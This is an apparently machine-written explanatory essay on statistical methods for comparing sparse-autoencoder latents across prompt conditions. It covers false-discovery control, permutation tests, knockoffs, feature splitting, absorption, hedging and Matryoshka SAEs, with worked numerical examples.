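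Genomics uses the same correction for the same reason. *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) compared eight groups of genes with 50 known gene sets, which took 400 tests and gave a Bonferroni cutoff of 0.000125. Three overlaps passed, and in the strongest, 26 of a group's 50 genes were in one known set ($p = 3.3 \times 10^{-9}$). An overlap with genes for allograft rejection, the immune response to transplanted tissue, failed Bonferroni but passed Benjamini-Hochberg, whose cutoff for the fourth smallest p-value is 0.0005.

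An FDR of 5% is an average over repeated experiments, so a particular list of 40 latents may have no false positives or ten. It also applies to the whole list, so if the researcher picks the six latents with the most interesting labels, the share of false positives among them could be much higher than 5%, especially if they come from the bottom of the list.

### Latents that vary together

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which applied Benjamini-Hochberg to p-values for groups of neurons, states that the procedure relies on independent experiments. The procedure's guarantee also holds under some kinds of positive dependence, but SAE latents don't clearly meet even that weaker condition. Some latents fire together because they respond to parts of the same feature. Others tend to exclude each other, either because they are dense latents with opposite directions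 or because TopK limits how many latents can be active at once. Carlson considers the usual assumptions about dependence implausible for SAE latents.

Dependence between latents often affects the reliability of a single list more than it affects the average error rate. Suppose 200 latents all respond to geometry. Most experiments would produce a list with none of them, but if one condition happened to have more geometry problems, the list could include nearly all 200.

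The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure of 2001 is valid under any dependence. It divides every point on the line by

$$c(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{i} \approx \ln m + 0.577.$$

For 8,000 latents this is about 9.6, so the 40th smallest p-value has to be below 0.000026 instead of 0.00025. This much stricter threshold protects against the worst possible dependence, which real latents are unlikely to have.

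A permutation test can instead use the dependence in the data. The max-statistic version works as follows:

1. Compute a statistic for every latent with the true condition labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, keeping each prompt's scores on all latents together.
3. Recompute every latent's statistic and write down only the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times.
5. For each latent, count the shuffles whose largest value is at least as big as that latent's true statistic. If there are $b$ of them, its corrected p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

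Shuffling the condition labels keeps each prompt's row of latent activations intact, so latents that vary together in the real data also vary together in the shuffles. Ten copies of one latent therefore raise the largest value no more than one copy would, whereas a Bonferroni correction would adjust for ten tests. With matched pairs, the researcher swaps the two labels within randomly chosen pairs. If prompts share templates, she should shuffle the labels by whole template rather than by prompt.

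*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) used this method on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct. It compared 1,633 answers to introspective questions, all containing words such as "consciousness", with 1,994 answers to practical requests such as recipes. Across 200 shuffles, the largest difference in mean activation averaged 1.43. Without shuffling, it was 31.55, and no shuffle came close. This rules out chance, but two groups of texts on such different subjects were almost certain to differ somewhere. The answers also came from only 40 prompts, so shuffling them individually makes the null range too narrow.

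The latent with that largest difference was only 15th in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's own ranking. With raw differences, a single latent with large activations can set a cutoff too high for latents with smaller activations to reach. Dividing each latent's difference by its own standard error makes the latents more comparable, and Carlson also recommends it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen considered a different standardization, dividing by the spread of differences across the dictionary, but rejected it because it gave larger values with random labels than with real ones. Random labels make nearly all the differences small, so the spread shrinks and the largest difference becomes larger relative to it.

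Carlson uses a related method that controls the chance of making $k$ or more false rejections, for a small $k$ chosen in advance. It simulates the $k$-th largest statistic instead of the largest, multiplying each text's deviation from the average by a random number, which preserves the correlations between latents. Carlson proves that this works for very large samples, but one condition is that $(\ln mn)^5/n$ goes to zero, where $n$ is the number of texts. In the invented experiment that ratio is about 2,200, so the proof offers little reassurance. Carlson also suggests a more useful check, which is to assign the labels at random, run the whole procedure and count the latents it reports, all of which must be false positives.

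### The smallest possible p-value

A permutation test with $B$ shuffles can't give a p-value below $1/(B+1)$, so a researcher who tests 32,768 latents separately would need about 655,000 shuffles to reach the Bonferroni cutoff. The max-statistic test already corrects for the number of latents, so its p-values only have to be below 0.05, and a thousand shuffles are enough.

The number of independent units also limits how small a p-value can be, and more shuffles can't change that limit. Baker and Li compared two groups of 13 training runs. There are $\binom{26}{13}$ ways to divide 26 runs into two such groups, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/\binom{26}{13} = 1.9 \times 10^{-7}$, however large the difference. With ten matched pairs of request wordings, each treated as one unit, the smallest possible p-value is $2/2^{10} \approx 0.002$. No latent could then pass Bonferroni,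 and Benjamini-Hochberg could report any only if at least 313 of the 8,000 latents reached that minimum. The max-statistic test could still report a single latent.

Fisher's test has a similar limit for latents that seldom fire. Take a latent that fires on $k$ of the 300 prompts in one condition and none in the other. No latent with $k$ firings could be more specific to its condition, and its two-sided p-value is

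$$p_{\min}(k) = 2 \times \frac{\binom{300}{k}}{\binom{600}{k}}.$$

| Firings, all in one condition | p-value | Strictest cutoff it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.061 | None, even without a correction |
| 10 | 0.0018 | 0.05, uncorrected |
| 13 | 0.00021 | Benjamini-Hochberg, 40 reported out of 8,000 |
| 15 | 0.000051 | Benjamini-Hochberg, 40 reported out of 32,768 |
| 18 | 0.0000059 | Bonferroni for 8,000 latents |
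| 20 | 0.0000014 | Bonferroni for 32,768 latents |

So a latent that fires on 5% of the step-by-step prompts and never on the others can't pass the Bonferroni threshold in this experiment. Feature splitting makes this worse by dividing a feature's firings among several latents. Using more prompts helps. A latent that fires on 2% of prompts in one condition and none in the other will reach 20 firings with about 1,000 prompts per condition.

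### Leaving out latents without looking at the labels

Testing latents that can't reach significance makes the correction stricter for the others. The researcher can remove them by counting how many prompts each latent fired on across the two conditions combined. She might keep only latents that fired on between 10 and 590 of the 600 prompts. The upper limit matters because a latent that fires on 599 prompts is as uninformative as one that fires on a single prompt. The Benjamini-Hochberg example assumes that 8,000 latents remain after this filter.

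This filter is safe because it ignores the condition labels. Fisher's test takes the total number of firings as given, and shuffling the labels doesn't change that total, so the filter can't preferentially keep latents that differ by chance. Geneticists similarly drop genes with low counts across all their samples. For McNemar's test, the filter should use the number of pairs in which the latent fired on exactly one prompt, since swapping the labels within pairs doesn't change it.

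Filtering latents by how much they differ between conditions is not safe. Suppose none of the 8,000 latents truly differs, and the researcher keeps the 300 with the largest differences. Their p-values will all be below about 0.04. If she then applies Benjamini-Hochberg as though she had tested only those 300, it will report all of them as significant, because the largest p-value only needs to be below 0.05. Carlson avoids filtering latents by how well they predict the groups, partly because such a filter gives the researcher another choice to tune, and recommends dropping only latents that never fire in the sample.

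Tarone's 1990 method uses the smallest p-value each test could produce to correct for multiple testing. A latent that can't reach the cutoff can't produce a false positive, so it shouldn't count towards the number of tests. The cutoff and the set of latents that count depend on each other, so the method finds the smallest $K$ such that at most $K$ latents could reach $\alpha/K$, then tests those latents at $\alpha/K$.

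Suppose 5,000 of the 8,000 latents fired on between 18 and 582 prompts. At $K = 5{,}000$, the cutoff is 0.00001. A latent that fired 18 times, all in one condition, can reach it, but with 17 firings the smallest possible p-value is 0.000012. Exactly 5,000 latents can therefore reach the cutoff, and the method stops there. The new cutoff is more than six times as lenient as the original one, but each extra firing roughly halves the smallest possible p-value, so the number of firings needed only falls from 20 to 18. Filtering also lowers the number needed under Benjamini-Hochberg, from 15 to 13 when the list has 40 latents. Filtering is worth doing because it has no downside, but it won't make a latent that fired eight times significant.

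### Exaggerated effects

A latent gets onto the list partly because of its true difference and partly because of luck. If the researcher estimates the differences from the same 600 prompts she used to select the latents, that luck will make her estimates too large, even if every latent on the list truly differs between conditions.

A latent might fire on about half the prompts, with a true difference of 0.10 in firing rate between conditions. With 300 prompts per condition, the standard error is about 0.041, so the observed difference has to be at least 0.15 to get a p-value below 0.00025. That is larger than the true difference. The latent has about an 11% chance of passing this cutoff, and when it passes, its observed difference averages 0.17. A paper that reports 0.17 would overstate the effect by 70%, and a repeat of the experiment would probably find a much smaller difference. The exaggeration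 is worst for effects that barely pass the cutoff.

Estimating the differences again on the held-out prompts removes this bias, because chance differences in the first set don't carry over to the new prompts. The held-out set also needs a much milder correction. If 40 candidates go forward, their Bonferroni cutoff is 0.05/40 = 0.00125. With 300 new prompts per condition, a latent that fires on 11 prompts in one condition and none in the other would pass. The researcher should report the new estimates for all 40, because reporting only those that pass again is a second selection and brings back some of the exaggeration.

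Baker and Li follow the same principle when they require a test to be run on different data from the data used to choose it. Guo and colleagues applied Benjamini-Hochberg within each task to 7,063 prompts, then used 1,755 others to estimate the effects of steering and ablation. In physics, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) selects latents on one set of events, then refits and scores its classifiers on held-out events. A researcher who trains her own SAE needs another set for training. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) splits 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training the SAE, 20% for scoring its latents and 20% for the final test.

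### The knockoffs study

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the FDR differently, with Model-X knockoffs. This method creates a fake copy of each latent, its knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other latents but no information of its own about the condition. It then trains a classifier on the real latents and the copies together. If a real latent helps predict the condition, the classifier should give it a larger weight than its copy.

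For latent $j$, let $\beta_j$ be the weight on the real activations and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ the weight on the copy. The statistic is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|.$$

For a latent with no real effect, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with $W_j \le -t$ is therefore an estimate of the number of false positives with $W_j \ge t$. The method chooses the smallest $t$ for which

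$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

Enkhbayar ran 4,096 film-review sentences through Pythia-70M, a small open model, and an SAE with 32,768 latents. The method needs more sentences than latents, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation. The classifier predicted whether a review was positive or negative. At $q = 0.1$, the method selected the 129 latents with $W_j$ of at least 0.158, so at most 11 latents had a $W_j$ of −0.158 or lower.

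The FDR guarantee depends on the copies being interchangeable with the originals. Enkhbayar generated them with a Gaussian model, which matches the means and correlations of the latents but not their sparsity. For example, one selected latent fires on only 5% of the sentences, so its original column is mostly zeros, while its copy is almost never exactly zero and often negative. Because the two are easy to tell apart, the true FDR could be above or below 10%. Enkhbayar acknowledges the Gaussian approximation in the abstract but claims control "regardless of the underlying distribution" in the introduction. Shuffling the sentiment labels and counting how many latents the method still selects would be a useful check, but Enkhbayar doesn't report one. All the results also come from a single random set of copies, and another set would produce a somewhat different list of latents.

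As evidence that the selected latents are real, Enkhbayar reports that their average $W_j$ is 5.4 times the average size of $W_j$ among the others, with a Cohen's d of 1.79 between the two groups. This evidence is circular because the method selected the latents for having a large $W_j$. Selecting from pure noise also produces a large gap. If you draw 512 random numbers from a normal distribution and select the largest 129, the expected ratio is about 2 and Cohen's d is about 2.7, which is higher than the value in the paper. The paper's larger ratio does suggest that the real distribution has a longer positive tail, but the selection rule has already used that information. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% is also weak evidence, since Enkhbayar measured it on the sentences used for training.

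Enkhbayar also concludes that about 25% of the latents encode sentiment information and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The method doesn't support this conclusion, because it controls false positives but can still miss any number of real effects. Under the method's own assumptions, the 180 latents whose $W_j$ was zero or negative imply at most about 360 true nulls, which leaves at least 150 latents with some signal.

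In this method, a latent is null if it adds nothing to the classifier's prediction given all the other latents. If two latents respond to the same feature, each may look redundant even though both differ strongly between positive and negative reviews. Fisher's test would report both. Knockoffs therefore test a different hypothesis from the step-by-step experiment, and a researcher who wants every differentially active latent shouldn't treat the unselected ones as noise. The 25% figure covers only the 512 most active latents, which are 1.6% of the dictionary.

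## Feature splitting and absorption

The tests so far treat each latent as a separate feature. But feature splitting, which spreads one feature over several latents, can hide a real difference between conditions. In feature absorption, a general latent can fail to activate where its feature is present because a more specific latent already includes that feature's direction. This can make the feature appear to differ between conditions when it doesn't.

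### From base64 to Brexit

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, when they compared dictionaries of different widths. In their best-known example, a smaller dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place: one for the letters in base64 text, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text (retold in Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*). Similarly, latents for mathematical text in general split into latents for particular kinds of mathematics in larger dictionaries.

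A wider dictionary can also represent features that the narrower one missed. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Templeton at Anthropic, in which a larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. When task conditions are compared, using more prompts can make up for the splitting of a feature but may not help with a feature the dictionary lacks.

The two are hard to tell apart by reading labels. Llama Scope started from a latent for historical events that harmed humanity, in a 32K dictionary at layer 15, and collected its nearest neighbours in two 32K dictionaries and one 128K dictionary. All 36 latents concerned wars, pandemics, disasters or similar events. The directions of even the least similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.28 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The highest similarity between any two of 131,072 random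 directions, as many as the 128K dictionary has latents, was about 0.10.

The conclusion that wider SAEs learn new features is based on the Brexit latent in the 128K dictionary. This evidence is weak, because the same latent would appear if the broader latent for historical movements had split.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues found a better test, called stitching. They add one latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent holds information the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call such a latent a reconstruction latent, and it can replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

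They applied this to eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and to two from Gemma Scope. Since trying every combination would take too long, they mostly classified latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary. They counted latents below 0.7 in GPT-2, or 0.4 in Gemma Scope, as novel.

The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have similarities to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29 on text where this latent fires and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error was also higher on this text, at 2.52 compared with 2.23, so the text is harder for both to reconstruct, but the increase was about twice as large in the smaller SAE, which lacks the latent.

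Widening a dictionary therefore does both at once. The exact proportions are uncertain because Leask and colleagues chose the similarity cutoffs by exploring the data. Stitching the Brexit latent into the 32K dictionary would directly test He and colleagues' claim.

### Latents made of other latents

Latents in a wide dictionary can still combine several simpler concepts, so a researcher cannot simply use the widest dictionary available. Leask and colleagues tested this with meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They took a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents and reconstructed its directions from 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby included sports,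 Ireland and words that start with R.

Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The other four were random latents from the dictionary, which made the test fairly easy. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so a large part of a typical latent isn't a combination of meta-latents. Still, the results make it unlikely that any SAE width yields a complete set of basic units. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the width to suit the task.

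When a researcher compares two conditions, a latent's label may therefore name the wrong part of a combination. Suppose a latent responds to geometry problems that come with a request to show the working. It will be more active on the step-by-step prompts even if both conditions contain the same geometry problems. If the label mentions only geometry, the researcher would look for a mistake in her prompts.

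### What splitting costs a comparison

Suppose a feature is present in 120 of the 300 step-by-step prompts and 60 of the 300 answer-only prompts. If a single latent tracks it perfectly, the difference in firing rate, in standard errors, is

$$z = \frac{0.40 - 0.20}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.30 \times 0.70 / 300}} \approx 5.3.$$

The p-value is about $9 \times 10^{-8}$, which passes even the Bonferroni cutoff for 32,768 latents.

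Now suppose another dictionary divides the feature equally among ten latents, and exactly one of them fires on each prompt that has the feature. Each latent fires on 12 step-by-step prompts and 6 answer-only prompts:

$$z = \frac{0.04 - 0.02}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.03 \times 0.97 / 300}} \approx 1.4.$$

The p-value is now about 0.15, so none of the ten latents passes even without a correction, although each is still twice as common in one condition as in the other. Each latent would need about 3,400 prompts per condition to have a 50% chance of reaching the Bonferroni cutoff.

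Splitting can also help by revealing differences that a broad latent hides. A broad latent for instructions about format might fire on 150 prompts in each condition and show no difference. A wider dictionary might divide it into a latent for numbered lists, which fires on 40 step-by-step prompts and 10 answer-only prompts, and a latent for short answers, which fires on 110 step-by-step prompts and 140 answer-only prompts. The difference for numbered lists is 4.4 standard errors from zero.

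### The first-letter task

Split latents are easy to recognize if someone looks for them. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent seems to work. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption*, which studied an easily checked feature, the first letter of a word.

They gave Gemma 2 2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to complete in the same way, and read the residual stream at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the raw activations and the correct answers. They then found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. In every Gemma Scope dictionary, the latents identified first letters less well than the probes did. Letter latents in low-L0 dictionaries were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those in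 high-L0 dictionaries missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones.

In one 16K dictionary at layer 3, latent 6510 detects words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and recall (the share of S words it fires on), is 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Instead, latent 1085 fires, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT".

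Latent 1085, the "short" latent, has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Zeroing it reduced the model's preference for S over other letters far more than zeroing any other latent did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from latent 1085 before zeroing it, the zeroing no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the letter from the part of the latent that points along the S direction.

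To measure how often this happens, they used four steps:

1. Find all the latents that share a letter, adding another one as long as it raises a probe's F1 by more than 0.03. This accounts for ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for "L" and "l".
2. Collect the words that all these latents miss but the linear probe classifies correctly.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much zeroing each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the others.
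4. Count the word as a case of absorption if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next one's.

The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Rates were higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0, with no clear pattern across layers. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained themselves for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, so it isn't limited to Gemma Scope.

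The measure probably undercounts absorption, since it leaves out words where several latents share the absorbed direction and words where the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to a later token. More importantly, spelling is an unusually favourable case for absorption. A given word's first letter never changes, so a latent for a word can always take over from the latent for its letter. Researchers therefore can't use these rates to estimate how often absorption affects a latent for, say, polite requests.

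### Why training favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers an SAE's training loss when one feature occurs only together with another. Call "starts with S" the parent feature and "short" the child. Let their directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular and have length 1. The proof considers a family of SAEs in which $\delta$ sets the amount of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The encoder rows $w$ and decoder directions $d$ are

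$$w_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad w_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

If only the parent is present, the activations are $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, and the reconstruction is $f_1$. If both are present, $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, so only the sparsity penalty can favour one value over another. If the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$ and together with the child with probability $p_{11}$, the expected L1 penalty is

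$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta).$$

The loss falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so it is lowest at complete absorption. In the toy experiment accompanying the proof, the parent feature is present 25% of the time and the child feature 5%, so complete absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof lets $d_2$ grow longer as $\delta$ rises. Many SAEs fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise they could lower the penalty by using longer directions and smaller activations. With a fixed length, $z_2$ has to rise to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to keep the reconstruction perfect. When both features are present, the sum of the activations is then $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. Absorption therefore still lowers the penalty, but by less than in the proof.

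Training isn't guaranteed to find the lower-loss solution, but it did in the toy experiment. An SAE with four latents recovered four independent features perfectly. When Chanin and colleagues made one of those features (the child) occur only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present.

In more realistic versions, absorption was only partial. When the parent's strength varied somewhat, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 with the child present, and did not fire if the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. If 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. Partial absorption may lower a latent's mean activation without changing its firing rate, so a test on means can give a wrong result where a test on firing rates would not.

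### A difference that isn't there

Suppose five of the ten pairs of requests in the invented experiment are polite in both versions, so that 150 of the 300 prompts in each condition are polite. One of the polite step-by-step requests begins "Could you walk me through", and the dictionary has a latent for that phrase that has absorbed the politeness direction. The general politeness latent does not fire on the 30 prompts with that request, so it fires on 120 step-by-step prompts and 150 answer-only prompts.

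If the researcher treats the prompts as unrelated, the difference is 2.5 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.014, which wouldn't survive a correction for thousands of tests. With matched pairs, the false difference looks much stronger. The latent fires only on the answer-only prompt in 30 pairs and only on the step-by-step prompt in none, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^{30} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}$. Treating each pair of requests as one unit prevents this mistake, because only one of the ten pairs shows any change. It wouldn't help if the absorbing phrase appeared in most of the step-by-step requests.

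Ordinary mistakes by a latent don't have this effect. Suppose a latent fires on a fraction $r$ of the prompts that have its feature and a fraction $f$ of those that don't. If the feature is present in fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the two conditions, and $r$ and $f$ are the same in both, the observed difference in firing rate is

$$(r - f)(p_1 - p_2).$$

This is smaller than the true difference, but it is zero when the true difference is zero. Absorption is a problem because it makes $r$ differ between conditions. In the politeness example, $r$ is 0.8 for the step-by-step prompts and 1 for the answer-only prompts.

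To check a general latent for absorption, the researcher can read the prompts on which it was unexpectedly silent and see which other latents fired there. She can also add up how much every active latent contributes along the general latent's direction $d_g$:

$$s = \sum_j z_j\,(d_j \cdot d_g).$$

In the proof's example, $s$ is $(1-\delta) + \delta = 1$ whenever the parent is present, however much absorption there is. If the difference between conditions disappears when she uses $s$ instead of the latent's own activation, absorption is a likely cause. $s$ also includes interference from unrelated latents, so it's better for checking a few candidates than for searching the whole dictionary. A linear probe for politeness, trained on other prompts, would be a more independent check.

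### Hedging and the wrong L0

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, but narrow dictionaries have a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe in *Feature Hedging*. If an SAE has a latent for one of two correlated features but no room for the other, it mixes part of the missing feature into that latent. Training encourages this because it reduces the reconstruction error.

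One of their examples has a single latent and two nested features. The parent occurs alone 30% of the time and with the child 10% of the time. Suppose the latent uses the same direction of length 1 for encoding and decoding, and that this direction leans from the parent towards the child by an angle $\theta$. The expected squared error works out as

$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

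A latent that points exactly at the parent ($\theta = 0$) has an error of 0.100. The error is lowest at about 17 degrees, where it is 0.070. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove this tilt in this case. If the two features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of the missing feature instead, and a stronger penalty doesn't remove that either.

At 17 degrees, the latent's activation is 0.96 when only the parent is present and 1.25 when the parent and child are both present. Suppose the parent is equally common in both conditions, but the child always accompanies it in the first and never in the second. The latent's mean activation will then be 30% higher in the first condition, and the researcher will probably attribute the difference to the parent.

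To measure hedging in real models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. They subtracted the movement along random directions and trained an unextended copy of the SAE for comparison. In Gemma 2 2B, the old directions moved most at widths of 4,096 and below, and still moved somewhat at 65,536, the largest width tested. Ordinary splitting might contribute to this movement, for example if a base64 latent shifts towards letters once a new latent covers the digits, but the trend with width is clear either way.

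The wrong L0 can also produce mixed latents (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, *Sparse but Wrong*, 2025). In their later synthetic benchmark, where the true L0 was 34, latents detected their features more often as the SAEs' L0 rose from 15 to 45, but they also fired wrongly more often. The best F1 for any kind of SAE was about 0.88, while linear probes trained on ground-truth labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Every feature in these data is a single direction by design, so complicated feature geometry can't explain the SAEs' errors.

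A low L0 therefore risks missed firings in the comparison, and a high L0 risks false ones. Repeating the comparison with a dictionary of the same width but a different L0 shows whether a difference between conditions depends on L0.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs are the main attempt to prevent absorption during training. They arrange the latents in nested sets, for example the first 128, the first 512 and so on up to the full dictionary. Each set $m$ has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it:

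$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \left( \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S_m \right).$$

A latent for words that start with S, if it belongs to a small set, can't rely on a "short" latent outside that set. The example from the proof shows how much this helps. Let the inner set contain only the parent's latent. When both features are present, the inner reconstruction is $(1-\delta)f_1$, so its squared error is $1 + \delta^2$. Adding the sparsity penalties of both sets gives a total loss of

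$$1 + \delta^2 + \lambda(3 - 2\delta),$$

which is smallest at $\delta = \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the parent's latent keeps 90% of its activation. In an ordinary SAE, any positive $\lambda$ favours complete absorption.

The constant 1 in that loss is the error from the child feature, which the inner set has no latent for. The parent's latent can reduce this error by mixing in some of the child's direction, which is called hedging. The smallest sets behave like very narrow SAEs, and Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs hedge more than ordinary ones. They improved the latents by changing each set's weight in the loss, but some absorption and hedging remained.

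On the synthetic benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the known features better than any other kind tested, even though they reconstructed poorly and had many dead latents at low L0. A researcher who suspects that a general latent has gaps has good reason to repeat the comparison with a Matryoshka SAE. Matryoshka SAEs are publicly available for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. Because they reconstruct activations less well, finding no differences with one is weaker evidence that none exist.

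### Repeating the test at several widths

Another remedy is to run the same comparison with both a narrow and a wide dictionary for the same layer. Splitting, absorption and hedging should each produce a different pattern of results.

| Fault | Encouraged by | Likely result in the narrower dictionary | Likely result in the wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | More latents for the same information | One latent with a large difference | Several latents with similar directions and small differences |
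| Absorption | Sparsity penalty or limit | A smaller false difference in the general latent | A larger false difference in the general latent |
| Hedging | Reconstruction error | A difference in a latent that mixes two features | A difference only in the latent for the feature that really changed |

These patterns are tendencies. The "short" example comes from a 16K dictionary, the narrowest in Gemma Scope, so choosing a narrower public dictionary won't rule out absorption. Chanin and colleagues conclude that changing the width or sparsity isn't enough to solve the problem. Two dictionaries can also differ just because their training started from different random weights.

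Testing both widths of Llama Scope at one layer involves about 164,000 latents, which lowers the Bonferroni cutoff to $3 \times 10^{-7}$. The unsplit latent in the earlier example, with a p-value of $9 \times 10^{-8}$, would still pass. But the researcher has to count the tests from both dictionaries, even if she reports only one list.

### Testing groups of latents

If ten latents share a feature, the researcher can test them together. She might record whether any of the ten fires on a prompt, which gives 120 prompts against 60 and restores the original $z$ of 5.3. She could also sum their activations, which keeps information about how strongly they fire.

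Deciding which latents belong together is difficult. Latents with similar decoder directions are good candidates for a split feature. A narrower dictionary can help define the groups. Each latent in the wide dictionary joins the narrow latent it most resembles, if their similarity exceeds a cutoff. This method would probably miss absorption, because the "short" latent had a similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, far below the cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.7 that Leask and colleagues used.

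Grouping latents that fire on the same prompts is useful for finding latents that respond to different parts of one situation, such as the greeting, the question and the thanks in a polite request. It would put the ten latents in the example in separate groups, because they never fire together.

A badly chosen group can hide the effect. Suppose the group of ten also includes an unrelated latent that fires on half the prompts in both conditions. The share of prompts on which any member fires is now 0.70 in one condition and 0.60 in the other, and $z$ drops from 5.3 to 2.6. Members with opposite differences can also cancel out, as the latents for numbered lists and short answers did. Single latents are therefore worth testing as well as groups. With 8,000 latents and 1,000 groups, the Bonferroni cutoff is $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$, only slightly stricter than the cutoff for the latents alone.

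### A pipeline built on clusters

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of latents to predict what a model will learn from preference data. Each prompt in the data has two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favour the chosen responses. The chosen and rejected responses are the two conditions, and each prompt provides a matched pair.

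They worked with Llama-3.1-8B and a public dataset called Dolci. Because large SAEs can split one behaviour among many narrow latents, they first grouped latents that tend to fire together. One version of their pipeline then works as follows:

1. For each pair of responses, add up how much each group of latents fires on the chosen and rejected responses together.
2. Use these totals to cluster the pairs by subject.
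3. Give each latent a score of +1 if it fires above a small threshold only on the chosen response, −1 if it does so only on the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Average these scores within each group of latents.
4. Compare a group's average score inside a cluster of pairs with its average outside, using Welch's test, a t-test that allows unequal variances.
5. Rank the results by effect size, and keep those with the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

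Step 4 uses other pairs as the baseline instead of zero because chosen responses may be longer, which would make many latents fire on them more often. Subtracting the average outside the cluster removes this general tendency.

Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by training the model and measuring how its responses changed. The predicted and actual changes in the groups of latents agreed closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.9. They also found with the pipeline that parts of Dolci reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the model scored lower on safety after DPO. A second version of the pipeline, which starts from groups of similar prompts, reached an $R^2$ of 0.58. The researchers expected it to do worse because many of those groups made up only about 0.1% of the data.

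These results are good evidence that the largest group differences are real, though they don't show how much testing single latents would have missed. On its own, the check in step 5 removes only about half of the false positives, because a result with no true effect has the same sign in both halves about half the time.

### Keeping a group test valid

The most useful idea in this pipeline for other comparisons is adding the chosen and rejected responses together in step 1. Swapping their labels doesn't change the total, so the clusters can't depend on which response people preferred. Bhalla and colleagues point out that the test would otherwise be circular.

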